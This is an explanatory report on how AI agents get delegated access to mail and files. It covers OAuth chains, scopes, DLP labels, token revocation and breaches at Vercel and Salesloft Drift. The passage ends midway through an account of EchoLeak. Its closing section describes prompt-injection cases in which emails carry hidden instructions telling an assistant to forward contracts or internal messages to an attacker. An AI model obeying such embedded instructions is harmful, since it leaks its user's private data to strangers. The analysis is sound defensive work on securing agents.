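Ana might ask her assistant to arrange a trip. The assistant passes the job to a travel agent, which calls a calendar agent to find a free week. Ana approved the assistant, but the calendar service receives a request from an agent she may never have heard of.

OAuth works well for one application that calls one service. South concludes that it also works for an agent with several tools inside a single company, where everyone trusts the same sign-in system. Longer chains of agents cause trouble because every service must verify that the request began with Ana and that no agent added permissions along the way.

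The token exchange standard can record a chain of agents by nesting one act field inside another. The calendar agent would be outermost, with the travel agent and the assistant nested inside. But Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and earlier agents are "informational only". So a calendar service that trusts the calendar agent but distrusts the travel agent can't use the nested record to refuse the request.

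Trusting the record also means trusting whoever issued the latest token. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes separate receipts that would let a service check earlier steps without relying only on that issuer.

Permissions should also shrink at each step, which South calls *scope attenuation*. Ana's assistant may be able to read her mail and calendar, but the calendar agent should receive only permission to see when she is free. According to *AI Identity*, this is difficult to enforce because no widely deployed token format carries a chain that every service can verify, and services don't share a vocabulary for comparing scopes. One company's permission to "view events" might include the guest list, while another's might show only busy times. The report concluded in April 2026 that no standard for such chains was ready for production use.

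*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more complete set of credentials. The user would have an ordinary identity token, and the agent would have its own, which could describe its abilities and limitations. A *delegation token* would link the two and specify what the user has authorised. It would have an expiry time or a way to check whether the user has withdrawn permission, and could include a summary of the agent's goal.

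Ana would sign the delegation token herself, so a service could verify that she had approved this agent. In ordinary OAuth, the sign-in system issues the token and certifies that she consented. South and colleagues would build on existing sign-in systems, which would register the agent and help services check the credentials. But ordinary users would need software to manage their signing keys, and they might approve a delegation token as carelessly as they approve a consent screen. The credentials also help only if services choose to check them.

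The OpenID Foundation paper that South edited describes two ways to narrow permissions along a chain of agents. In the first, each agent exchanges its token for a weaker one at a central sign-in system. That system can apply the company's policies and withdraw access more easily, but every exchange adds a delay. In the second, agents use tokens that the holder can restrict without contacting the issuer, such as Macaroons and Biscuits. These suit agents that work across many organisations, but withdrawing permission is harder because copies may have spread without the issuer's knowledge.

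An agent in the chain may also need permission that Ana hasn't given, at a time when she isn't using the chat window. South recommends a standard called CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) for this. The agent asks the sign-in system for approval, the system sends a prompt to Ana's phone, and the agent can work on other parts of the task until she answers. *AI Identity* objects that people can't answer prompts as fast as autonomous agents can generate them. South shares the concern and suggests that users or administrators set general policies in advance and reserve prompts for unusual or risky requests.

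Ending a chain is difficult too. Under the token exchange standard, a new token isn't closely linked to the one it replaced. If Ana withdraws her assistant's access, the calendar agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the companies involved have built a way to cancel it. South recommends that sign-in systems send security alerts to the services they work with, using a protocol called the Shared Signals Framework. The paper also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. If the calendar agent's token allows five requests, the agent can't make a sixth, even if news of the cancellation arrives late.

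## How much of the user's access does the agent inherit?

An agent with delegated access can usually reach everything that both its scopes and its user's permissions allow, except what policy excludes. This is often far more than its task requires. Ana's assistant may need a few dozen messages to summarise her week, but the scope that lets it read them also covers the rest of her mailbox.

### The rule for effective access

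A short formula gives the agent's *effective access*, E:

**E = (S ∩ U) − P**

The agent can open any item that its scopes cover and the user may open, except items that policy excludes.

In Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, the "effective permission" is the overlap between the permissions granted to the agent through consent and the user's own access. According to Microsoft, the service that holds the data determines the user's access, using such things as ownership, group membership and the list of people with access to a file.

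The same scope can therefore give an agent access to very different amounts of data. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* gives the example of a delegated permission to update user profiles. If the signed-in user is an application administrator, the application can update every profile in the organisation. If the user has no administrator role, it can update only that user's own profile. An assistant that is fairly harmless when acting for Ana could do much more damage when acting for her IT manager.

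Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana's mailbox holds 40,000 messages. Mail.Read covers all of them and Ana may open all of them, so S ∩ U contains 40,000 messages. Her company's policy bars AI tools from reading 500 of them, which leaves 39,500. The assistant needs 60 of these to write this week's summary, or about 0.15% of what it can read.

Now suppose the developer adds a feature that finds documents before a meeting, and the assistant asks for a file scope. Ana has 2,000 files of her own and can open another 30,000 that belong to colleagues. Policy excludes 300 of her colleagues' files. According to Microsoft, Files.Read covers the user's own files, while Files.Read.All covers every file the user can access. (On personal accounts, Files.Read also covers files that other people have shared with the user.)

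| Scopes the assistant holds | Messages it can read | Files it can read | Total | Needed for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail.Read | 39,500 | 0 | 39,500 | 60 |
| Mail.Read and Files.Read | 39,500 | 2,000 | 41,500 | 60 |
| Mail.Read and Files.Read.All | 39,500 | 31,700 | 71,200 | 60 |

The summary is no better in the last row than in the first, but the assistant can access almost twice as many files. Most of the additional files belong to people who never approved the assistant and may not know that Ana uses one.

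These totals count only what the assistant can read. If it also obtained Mail.Send, the totals wouldn't change, but it could send email to anyone in Ana's name. A full calculation would count reading a message and deleting it as separate items in each set.

Effective access also changes after Ana consents. If a colleague shares a folder of 400 files with her on Wednesday, an assistant with Files.Read.All can read them that day too, unless policy excludes them. Nobody has to approve anything new, because the scope covers whatever Ana can open at the time of each request.

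### What the common mail scopes cover

Scopes are coarse because they describe a kind of data and a kind of action, such as reading mail, but generally not a task. This suits an ordinary mail program, which has to display the whole mailbox. The table shows what the most relevant scopes allow for Gmail, as Google describes them, and for Microsoft Graph.

| Service | Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
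| Gmail | gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message |
| Gmail | gmail.readonly | Read all messages and settings |
| Gmail | gmail.send | Send mail as the user |
| Gmail | gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail |
| Gmail | gmail.modify | Read, compose and send mail, but not delete it permanently without going through the bin |
| Gmail | mail.google.com | All of the above, and immediate permanent deletion |
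| Microsoft Graph | Mail.ReadBasic | Read messages without their bodies, previews or attachments |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.Read | Read the user's mailbox |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.Read.Shared | Read the user's own mail and any shared mail the user can open |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.ReadWrite | Create, read, update and delete mail, but not send it |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.Send | Send mail as the user and save a copy in Sent Items |

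None of these scopes can be limited by date, sender or subject, so Ana can't approve only "this week's messages" or "everything except my doctor". Google has narrower scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail, but these allow access to a message only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it. They wouldn't work for an assistant that prepares a summary while Ana is asleep.

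The metadata scopes leave out the body of each message, which is the most sensitive part. An assistant with only these scopes could tell Ana who had written to her and how often, but it could not summarise the messages.

A cautious user might want an assistant that can draft replies but not send them, but every Gmail scope that allows drafting also allows sending. Microsoft separates the two, but an agent that saves drafts needs Mail.ReadWrite, which also lets it delete Ana's messages. A developer can still build a Gmail assistant without a sending tool, but its token would allow it to send. If someone stole the token, or the developer later added a sending tool, Ana's original consent would already cover the new use.

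Mail.ReadWrite also currently lets an application change the subject, text or recipients of a message that has already arrived. Ana's assistant could mistakenly alter her only copy of a customer's message. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that Mail.ReadWrite will stop allowing this on 31 December 2026. Applications will then need a separate permission, which only an administrator can approve, to change these parts of any message that isn't a draft.

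A scope can also grant more access than its name suggests. One of Microsoft's delegated permissions, displayed as "Read all groups", lets an application read the membership, calendars, conversations and files of every group the user can access.

Google sorts its scopes into three classes by sensitivity. The scope for sending mail is "sensitive", the middle class, and the scope for reading the mailbox is "restricted", the strictest. Developers who store restricted data on their servers or transmit it must pass a security assessment. Google's developer policy lists AI-generated summaries among the approved uses of Gmail data and forbids developers to request permissions for features they haven't built yet. These rules may keep careless developers away from people's mail, but they don't narrow any scope, so an approved summariser with gmail.readonly can still read the entire mailbox.

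### Access that nobody noticed

People often have access rights they have forgotten or never knew about. Ana may have joined a pay review three years ago and kept access to its folder. A colleague may have opened a document library to the whole company because that was easier than listing twelve names. These files have always been in U, but they have stayed private in practice because Ana doesn't look for them.

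An agent with Files.Read.All greatly weakens this kind of privacy. Suppose Ana asks it to prepare her for a meeting with Tom. It searches everything she can open for his name and finds the old pay review. Every permission check has worked as designed, but Ana now knows Tom's salary, and she could easily pass it on by forwarding the briefing without reading it closely.

Workplace search engines raised the same problem before AI agents did, since they also show people files they can open but didn't know existed. But a search engine requires more effort from Ana, who has to think of the right words, open the results and read them. An agent can run many searches, read every result and combine details from several documents while answering a question that had nothing to do with pay.

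An agent can't always find a carelessly shared file. On some services, a company-wide link makes a file searchable only for people who have already opened the link, so the agent may be unable to find the file until the user clicks the link. If a folder grants access directly to all staff, the agent can find the files in it even if the user has never opened them.

Security vendors often raise this subject. Bastion's *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails*, for example, describes oversharing across Microsoft 365 as a bigger problem than the Copilot fault discussed below. Because Bastion has a commercial interest in the matter, its concern is weak evidence of how common oversharing is. The permission rules show that an agent can expose forgotten access, but not how much of it a typical employee has.

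An employer could roughly measure how much unfamiliar material an agent could bring into a person's work by comparing the files that person is allowed to open with the files they have opened in the past year. A large difference wouldn't prove that the access was a mistake, because people may need an archive only once in a decade.

### Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention

Administrators can set policies that keep some of this material out of an agent's reach. In Microsoft 365, a *sensitivity label* marks a file or message as, for example, Confidential. An administrator can then write a *data loss prevention* (DLP) rule that determines what software may do with anything that carries the label. Without such a rule, the label may do nothing to stop an AI assistant from using the material.

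Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) demonstrates a rule that keeps Copilot from processing emails, Office documents and PDFs with a Confidential label. The test used a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. The rule worked, but anyone who asked would still have learned that a confidential message about Project Bunny existed. For some subjects, such as a planned merger, the existence of such a message could be the most important part.

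Such rules have other gaps. Microsoft (2025) announced that its DLP protection for labelled email would apply only to messages sent on or after 1 January 2025. If Ana has kept ten years of mail, the rule won't protect most of it, even if the older messages are labelled. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) extends the protection of labelled files to all storage locations.

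Administrators can also hide whole SharePoint sites, where companies keep shared documents, from Copilot. Office 365 IT Pros recommends this feature, called Restricted Content Discovery, for sites with sensitive information. It could have kept the pay review out of Ana's briefing even if nobody had labelled the files.

Both of these controls are aimed at Copilot. A rule that keeps Copilot away from a message doesn't by itself stop another company's assistant from reading it through Microsoft Graph with a Mail.Read token. P can therefore differ between two agents that work for the same person with the same scopes, and an administrator who has restricted one hasn't necessarily restricted the other.

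### Permissions that Microsoft blocks for agents

Microsoft also refuses to grant some permissions to any agent that has an agent identity in its directory. Of the four examples it lists, three would let the agent manage all applications, all roles or all user accounts. The fourth, Directory.AccessAsUser.All, would give it the signed-in user's own access to the company directory. Even an administrator can't consent to these on an agent's behalf. Microsoft reasons that such powers assume "a human administrator with careful intent", whereas an agent can act quickly, unpredictably and on a large scale.

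The block protects Ana's company more than her mailbox. An agent identity can still receive Mail.Read and Files.Read, because Microsoft doesn't consider these highly privileged when they cover only one user's data. In the example above, the agent could still read all 39,500 messages.

Microsoft applies a similar block to administrator roles, which an organisation might assign to an agent directly. An agent can't become a Global Administrator or a User Administrator. Microsoft's guidance describes the remaining roles as "lower privileged" and gives a reader role as an example, but its list of permitted roles also includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, the roles that run a company's mail system and shared document sites. An organisation therefore can't rely on this list to keep its agents away from sensitive data.

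### The Copilot Chat fault of 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails that data loss prevention rules should have kept from it. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued a service alert (CW1226324) on 3 February. In the alert, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders don't seem to have been affected.

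The fault appeared in the "work" tab of Copilot Chat, which answers questions using a person's emails, documents and other company data. Suppose Ana had sent a labelled message about a legal dispute and later asked Copilot what was happening with that client. Copilot should have withheld the contents of her message, but it could summarise them.

The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that the alert got little attention until BleepingComputer, a technology news site, covered it two weeks later. The Stack suggests this was partly because Microsoft had described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds more like bad summaries than a failure to enforce a security rule.

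Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. On 10 February, it said it was still distributing the fix to affected systems and that some customers had confirmed it worked. It expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. A spokesperson told Windows Report that the company had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*).

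The number of people affected is unclear. TechInformed examined public copies of Microsoft's incident notices and found no figure for the organisations or emails involved, and no date for when the defect entered the software. The defect was present by 21 January, when customers reported it, but may have been introduced earlier. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that Britain's National Health Service flagged the problem internally.

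Microsoft's main defence was that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Copilot was showing users summaries of emails they had written themselves. Microsoft added that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

Critics replied that the labels were there to restrict Copilot, whatever the user was allowed to see. According to TechRepublic, the organisations had configured everything correctly, but their email was still processed by "an AI that was never supposed to touch it". Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, accepts that users saw only material they had permission to see, but still classes the incident as a failure of policy enforcement. Office 365 IT Pros concludes that "a policy is a policy",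 though it concedes that the drafts might matter less because the people who wrote them hadn't shared them with anyone.

Microsoft's defence concerns U, the material Ana may open, and the fault didn't change that. But the critics are concerned with P, the material her company had decided to keep from the assistant. If 120 of the 500 excluded messages in the earlier example were in Sent Items and Drafts, the fault would have raised the assistant's effective access from 39,500 messages to 39,620, while Ana's own access would have stayed at 40,000.

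The critics' argument that the control failed is the stronger one. Ana's company might have promised a client that no AI system would process its documents. Ana would have been entitled to reread her own email about those documents, but a Copilot summary of it would still have broken the promise. Microsoft's claim that the policies "remained intact" is true only in the sense that nobody had changed the settings. Copilot wasn't applying the policies in two of the folders that hold messages users write.

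Microsoft's point limits how serious the incident was, because the fault didn't let Ana read a colleague's confidential mail, as a failure in the checks on U might have done. The incident also shows that the parts of the formula can fail separately, since the mail service could keep checking Ana's rights correctly while Copilot ignored a rule about what to leave out.

Administrators can test such a rule by placing a labelled message in each folder and asking the assistant about it. Office 365 IT Pros questions how Microsoft tests its software, because it considers Sent Items an obvious folder to check. The site's own Project Bunny test did not detect the problem because the fix had already reached its systems.

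## What changes when the agent holds a token instead of the user's password?

When an agent holds a token, the user doesn't have to share a password, the agent can do only what the token's scopes allow, and the user can revoke its access without affecting other programs. But that access can last for months after a single click, and someone who steals the token may not need the password or a second sign-in step.

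### Three ways to let an agent in

Ana could give the assistant her password, let it use a browser where she is already signed in, or connect it to her mailbox with a token.

| | Password | Logged-in browser session | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything Ana can | Everything the site offers Ana after she signs in | Only what the scopes cover and Ana may open |
| Can the service tell the agent from Ana? | Usually not | Usually not | It can identify the application, and sometimes the agent |
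| How Ana ends the access | She changes her password | She signs out | She disconnects the assistant |
| Two-step sign-in | The agent needs the second step too | Ana completes it before the agent starts | Ana completes it when she connects the assistant, and renewals normally skip it |
| Ana changes her password | The agent can't sign in again | The session may continue, depending on the service | The token may keep working, depending on the service and scopes |
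| Ana leaves the company | The agent can't sign in once the company disables her account | The session may last until its cookie expires | Renewals stop once the company disables her account, but the last access token may work for about an hour |

An agent with Ana's password could change her security settings as well as read her mail. If she used two-step sign-in, the agent would also need something such as a code from her phone, which she could pass on each time. Some services also let her create an *app password*, a separate password for a program that can't handle the second step. App passwords are easy to forget, and Google tells administrators to revoke them as a separate step when an employee leaves.

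A browser agent doesn't need the password. When Ana signs in to a website, the site stores a *session cookie* in her browser, a small piece of data that identifies her each time she loads a page. The agent uses that session. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a version that runs the browser on remote computers. ChatGPT pauses while the user signs in, and the password goes directly to the browser without reaching the model. OpenAI doesn't store the password, but it saves the cookies so the agent can return to the site later.

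A cookie has no scopes, so limits on a browser agent come mostly from the company that makes it. In Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has since phased out, the agent couldn't download files or install extensions, and it paused on financial sites to make sure the user was watching (OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*). It could also work logged out, without the user's cookies. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a check that blocks actions that don't match the user's request. Anthropic says that, by default, Claude's side panel pauses only when something needs approval.

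These safeguards restrict the agent, but Ana's mail service doesn't enforce them, so someone who copied the cookie could use her session without them. When OpenAI closed Atlas, it told users who wanted to export their cookies to treat them as sensitive data (OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work*).

The mail service enforces the token's scopes, even if the assistant malfunctions or a thief uses the token. A thief who breaks into the assistant's servers also won't find a password that Ana may have reused elsewhere. She can disconnect the assistant without changing her password, but this doesn't delete the mail it has already copied.

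### How long the access lasts

Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most applications, according to its *Refresh tokens*, but each renewal brings a new token, so an assistant that prepares a summary every morning may never reach the limit. Google's refresh tokens can stop working after six months without use, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026). This cuts off assistants that no longer run, but not one that still reads Ana's mail every day after she has stopped reading its summaries.

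Microsoft doesn't cancel the old refresh token when it issues a replacement. It tells developers to delete the old one securely. If a developer leaves a copy in a backup, someone who finds it may still be able to use it.

When the assistant renews its token, Microsoft's system checks the company's policies again and can refuse to issue a new one if, for example, an administrator has disabled Ana's account (Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*). But Ana doesn't have to confirm that she still wants the assistant.

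In *Agent identity architectures*, Li (2026) argues that an agent running on remote servers should get its authority from the user again at the start of each task, through a token that expires when the task ends. Li works for 1Password, which sells software for managing such credentials. The proposal would leave much less for a thief to steal, but it's awkward when the assistant prepares a summary overnight, because Ana is asleep and can't grant the authority.

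People often change their password when they suspect that someone has got into their account. Whether this stops an agent depends on the service:

- **Microsoft:** If the assistant runs on a server that can keep a secret, its refresh token keeps working after Ana changes her own password. An administrator's reset cancels the token if the administrator uses the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre, but not the Azure portal.
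- **Google, with access to mail:** A password change cancels both the access token and the refresh token, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. Programs built with Apps Script, Google's own scripting tool, are an exception.
- **Google, with access only to the calendar:** The refresh token keeps working, according to Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*.

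Signing out doesn't reliably end an agent's access either, because Microsoft's single sign-out ends browser sessions but leaves refresh tokens working. If Ana signs out on Friday evening, a browser agent loses its access, but an assistant with a token can still deliver her summary on Monday. To stop it, she or an administrator has to revoke the token.

When Ana leaves the company, Microsoft recommends disabling her account and revoking her refresh tokens. The assistant then can't get a new access token, but its current one normally lasts up to an hour. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, states that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token early. Microsoft is closing this gap with a feature that lets supported applications reject such tokens almost immediately. Microsoft still can't directly end a session that another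 company's website started with its own cookie.

Some employers suspend a former employee's Google account instead of deleting it, so that they can retrieve files later. According to Nudge Security's *OAuth grants* (2023), suspension leaves the employee's OAuth approvals in place. If an administrator reactivates the account to find a document, the assistants the employee had approved may regain access too. Nudge Security sells software that removes these approvals, but Google's checklist also lists revoking tokens separately from changing the password.

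### Why vendors become targets

A vendor that runs an assistant for 10,000 people may hold 10,000 refresh tokens. A thief who breaks into the vendor might get into everyone's accounts, while breaking into Ana's laptop might expose only hers. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* calls such a vendor a "high-value token vault". Arcade has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells security tools for agents, but the danger follows from how vendors store tokens. An application normally has to supply its own secret with a refresh token, but that secret offers little protection if the vendor keeps both in the same place.

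Vendors that save session cookies create a similar target, and a stolen cookie isn't limited by scopes. Storing passwords would be even worse. Tokens reduce what a thief can do with each account if users have granted narrow permissions.

### The Vercel breach of April 2026

Vercel runs a cloud platform where other companies host their websites. In April 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through an AI tool that an employee used.

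The tool was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai released in June 2025. Its agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. An optional feature let the agents act in a user's other applications through a third company's service. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a customer. Neither company's statement lists the scopes that "Allow All" covered.

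CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* traces the attack to February 2026. Researchers at Hudson Rock, a security firm, found that a Context.ai employee had searched for cheats for the game Roblox and picked up malware that steals login details. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in the systems it ran on Amazon's cloud. It hired investigators, warned one customer and shut those systems down.

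Context.ai didn't learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens as well. Shutting down Context.ai's servers would not by itself have stopped Google from accepting those tokens.

The attacker then moved from one holder of access to the next:

| Who held the access | What it opened | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai | Its users' accounts at other services, including the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account | Stole tokens and used one to get into the employee's account |
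| The Vercel employee | A Workspace account and a Vercel account | Took over the first and used it to reach the second |
| Vercel | Its internal systems and its customers' stored settings | Moved through the systems and read some of the settings |
| Vercel's customers | Databases and other services, using keys kept in those settings | May have gained the means to enter them |

The settings were *environment variables*, values that a customer's software reads when it runs. They often include database passwords and keys to other services. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back, but Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that this protection was off by default.

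Vercel (2026) says the attacker decrypted variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. It calls these variables "non-sensitive", but they could include keys and passwords, and it told customers to replace any they had stored this way. Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers, then found a small number of additional accounts in a wider review. The attacker also got employee information and internal logs, according to Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026).

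In April, Vercel had no evidence that the attacker had read variables marked as sensitive (VPN Central's *Vercel confirms security incident after attackers claim access to internal systems*). It also checked the software packages it publishes for other developers, with help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, and found no tampering. An altered package could have spread the attack to many more companies. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a known hacking group, claimed to be selling Vercel's source code and databases, but a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an imposter.

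It isn't clear when the stolen keys began to circulate. Trend Micro describes a Vercel customer who said OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, that one of his keys had leaked. He said he had stored that key only on Vercel. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach by then. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October.

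Vercel emphasised that the attack began at Context.ai, while Context.ai pointed out that Vercel's settings appeared to let an employee grant broad permissions. Both explanations are probably right. Context.ai lost the token, but Vercel's settings seem to have let it carry those permissions, and Vercel's defaults left customers' keys readable to an intruder.

Neither company suggests that an AI model did anything wrong. Any application that stored the same tokens could have exposed Vercel in the same way. Agents make the problem more common because they are most useful when people connect them to many services.

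### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

A larger theft had happened in a similar way eight months earlier. Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft, held tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, which many companies use to store customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker took those tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the attacker used them to export Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August, and to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google knew of at least 700 victims (The Record's *Salesloft*). The limits on the tokens helped, because the attacker could reach only Workspace accounts that someone had connected to Drift, and Google could revoke Drift's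 email tokens without making those users change their passwords.

### Would granting less have been enough?

Much of the early commentary on the Vercel breach concluded that the employee should have granted fewer permissions. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) accepts that this would have reduced the damage but considers it "necessary but not sufficient". It bases this on what it calls the Clean Source Principle, that a system is only as secure as everything that controls it. Once the employee clicked "Allow All", the security of Vercel's Workspace depended partly on Context.ai's servers and its employees' computers.

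SpecterOps adds that limiting permissions doesn't tell a company which tools its employees have connected, or what a thief could reach from each one. It wants companies to map these paths and close them before an attacker finds them. It sells software for this, so it has a reason to play down the cheaper remedy of limiting permissions.

Vercel hasn't explained how the attacker moved from the employee's Workspace account into its systems, so it's unclear how much a narrower grant would have helped. Trend Micro lists several possible routes, including a shared sign-in, passwords found in email or documents, and another connected tool. A program that makes presentations doesn't need to read all of someone's mail. If its token had covered only the files it created, the attacker would have had access to much less and might not have reached Vercel's systems.

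Ana's mail assistant is a harder case, because it needs Mail.Read to do its job. A thief who stole her token from the vendor could search her mailbox for passwords or read the reset links that other services send her. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker in the Drift thefts mainly wanted to collect credentials, and they saw the attacker search the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys. Read permission can therefore give a thief access to other systems if the data contains credentials for them.

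SpecterOps is right about such cases, although a company can close some onward paths without mapping all of them. If Vercel had protected every environment variable by default, the attacker would have found far fewer usable keys, whatever the employee had granted. An administrator could also have blocked unapproved applications, which would have prevented the "Allow All" grant and every path that began with it.

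## What happens when an email contains instructions for the agent?

An agent that reads an email containing instructions may follow them as if they came from its user, using the user's access. The mail service can't stop this by checking the agent's token, because the token is genuine and the user could have made the same request. Programmers ran into this problem decades before AI agents existed.

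### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

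Customers could also name a file where the compiler would save debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a *confused deputy*, a program that has legitimate authority and mistakenly uses it for someone who lacks it. A mail assistant can make the same mistake:

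| | Tymshare | Ana's mail |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The assistant |
| Its authority | Permission to write in its own directory | A token for Ana's mailbox |
| The person without authority | The customer | A stranger who emails Ana |
| What that person supplies | The name of the billing file | An instruction in the email |
| What checks the request | The operating system | The mail service |
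| The result | The compiler overwrites the billing records | The assistant sends Ana's messages to the stranger |

Suppose Ana's assistant can read and send mail, and a stranger's email tells it to forward her latest contract to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it searches for the contract. The mail service confirms that the token is valid and includes Mail.Read, and that Ana may open the message containing the contract. When the assistant sends the contract, the service confirms that the token includes Mail.Send. No company policy excludes the contract, so it falls within the assistant's effective access.

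Every check has passed, but the assistant has done what the stranger wanted. The token shows whose access the assistant is using, but it doesn't record where the instruction came from. A token that names both Ana and the assistant doesn't help, because it still doesn't identify the stranger.

Hardy attributes the compiler's mistake to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had its own permission to write the statistics and the customer's permission to write the debugging file, and it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. He recommends *capabilities*, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

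Ana's assistant has a slightly different problem. All its authority over her mailbox comes from Ana, but the text it reads comes from many people. Limiting each request to the rights of the person who made it would stop the stranger, who has no right to see the contract, but only if the assistant could tell that the request came from the stranger and not from Ana.

Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. Similarly, a developer who adds Mail.Send to a summariser can make it much more dangerous without changing how it reads mail.

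### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text in material an AI model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the model receives both Ana's request and her emails as text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains, has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers can mark outside text and train a model to ignore commands in it, but the model may still follow them.

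Email makes this especially difficult because legitimate messages often contain instructions. If Ana's manager writes "Please send Tom the signed form by Friday", the assistant should mention the request in her summary, but it shouldn't send the form just because her manager wrote that. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a defence should consider whether the instruction is for the user or the assistant, which actions suit the current task, and whether the user asked for the proposed action.

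An attacker may need to know only Ana's email address. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of an email with hidden text instructing an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and wait for them to ask their agents for a summary.

Criminals have begun to hide instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found emails designed to manipulate both people and their assistants.

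### Three conditions for a data leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- the agent can access private data;
- it reads text that an attacker might control;
- it can communicate with the outside world.

A mail assistant meets the first two conditions by reading Ana's inbox. Whether it meets the third depends on its tools, and tools other than sending email can be enough. An assistant that can invite guests to a calendar event could put private information in the invitation, and one that can change a file's permissions could give the attacker access to the file.

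An assistant that can only summarise seems to fail the third condition. If its token covers only Mail.Read and it shows Ana plain text, a hostile email can't make it send her contract to anyone. But the way an application displays the summary can also matter:

| Ana's assistant | Can data leave? | What a hostile email might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a plain-text summary | Not directly | A false or incomplete summary |
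| Shows a summary with links | Yes, if Ana clicks | A link that carries private data to the attacker |
| Shows a summary that loads content from outside servers | Yes, without a click | A leak as soon as the summary appears |
| Saves drafts for Ana to send | Yes, if she sends one unread | A draft that contains private data |
| Sends mail by itself | Yes | A leak while Ana is asleep |

Even the plain-text assistant can do harm. A hostile email might make it leave out a warning from Ana's bank, or falsely report that a supplier has changed its account number. She might then send money to the attacker herself. Willison's conditions describe when an agent can leak data, but an agent that doesn't meet all of them can still mislead its user.

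The second condition is hard to remove. The assistant could ignore email from outside Ana's company, but then she would lose summaries of her customers' messages. A colleague might still forward her a stranger's message, which would put the stranger's text inside an internal email.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that met all three conditions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could have used a single email to steal a company's confidential information.

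Copilot could read the user's email and any files the user could open. The attacker had no account at the company and couldn't ask Copilot anything, but could send an employee an email containing hostile instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal material and follow the attacker's instructions.

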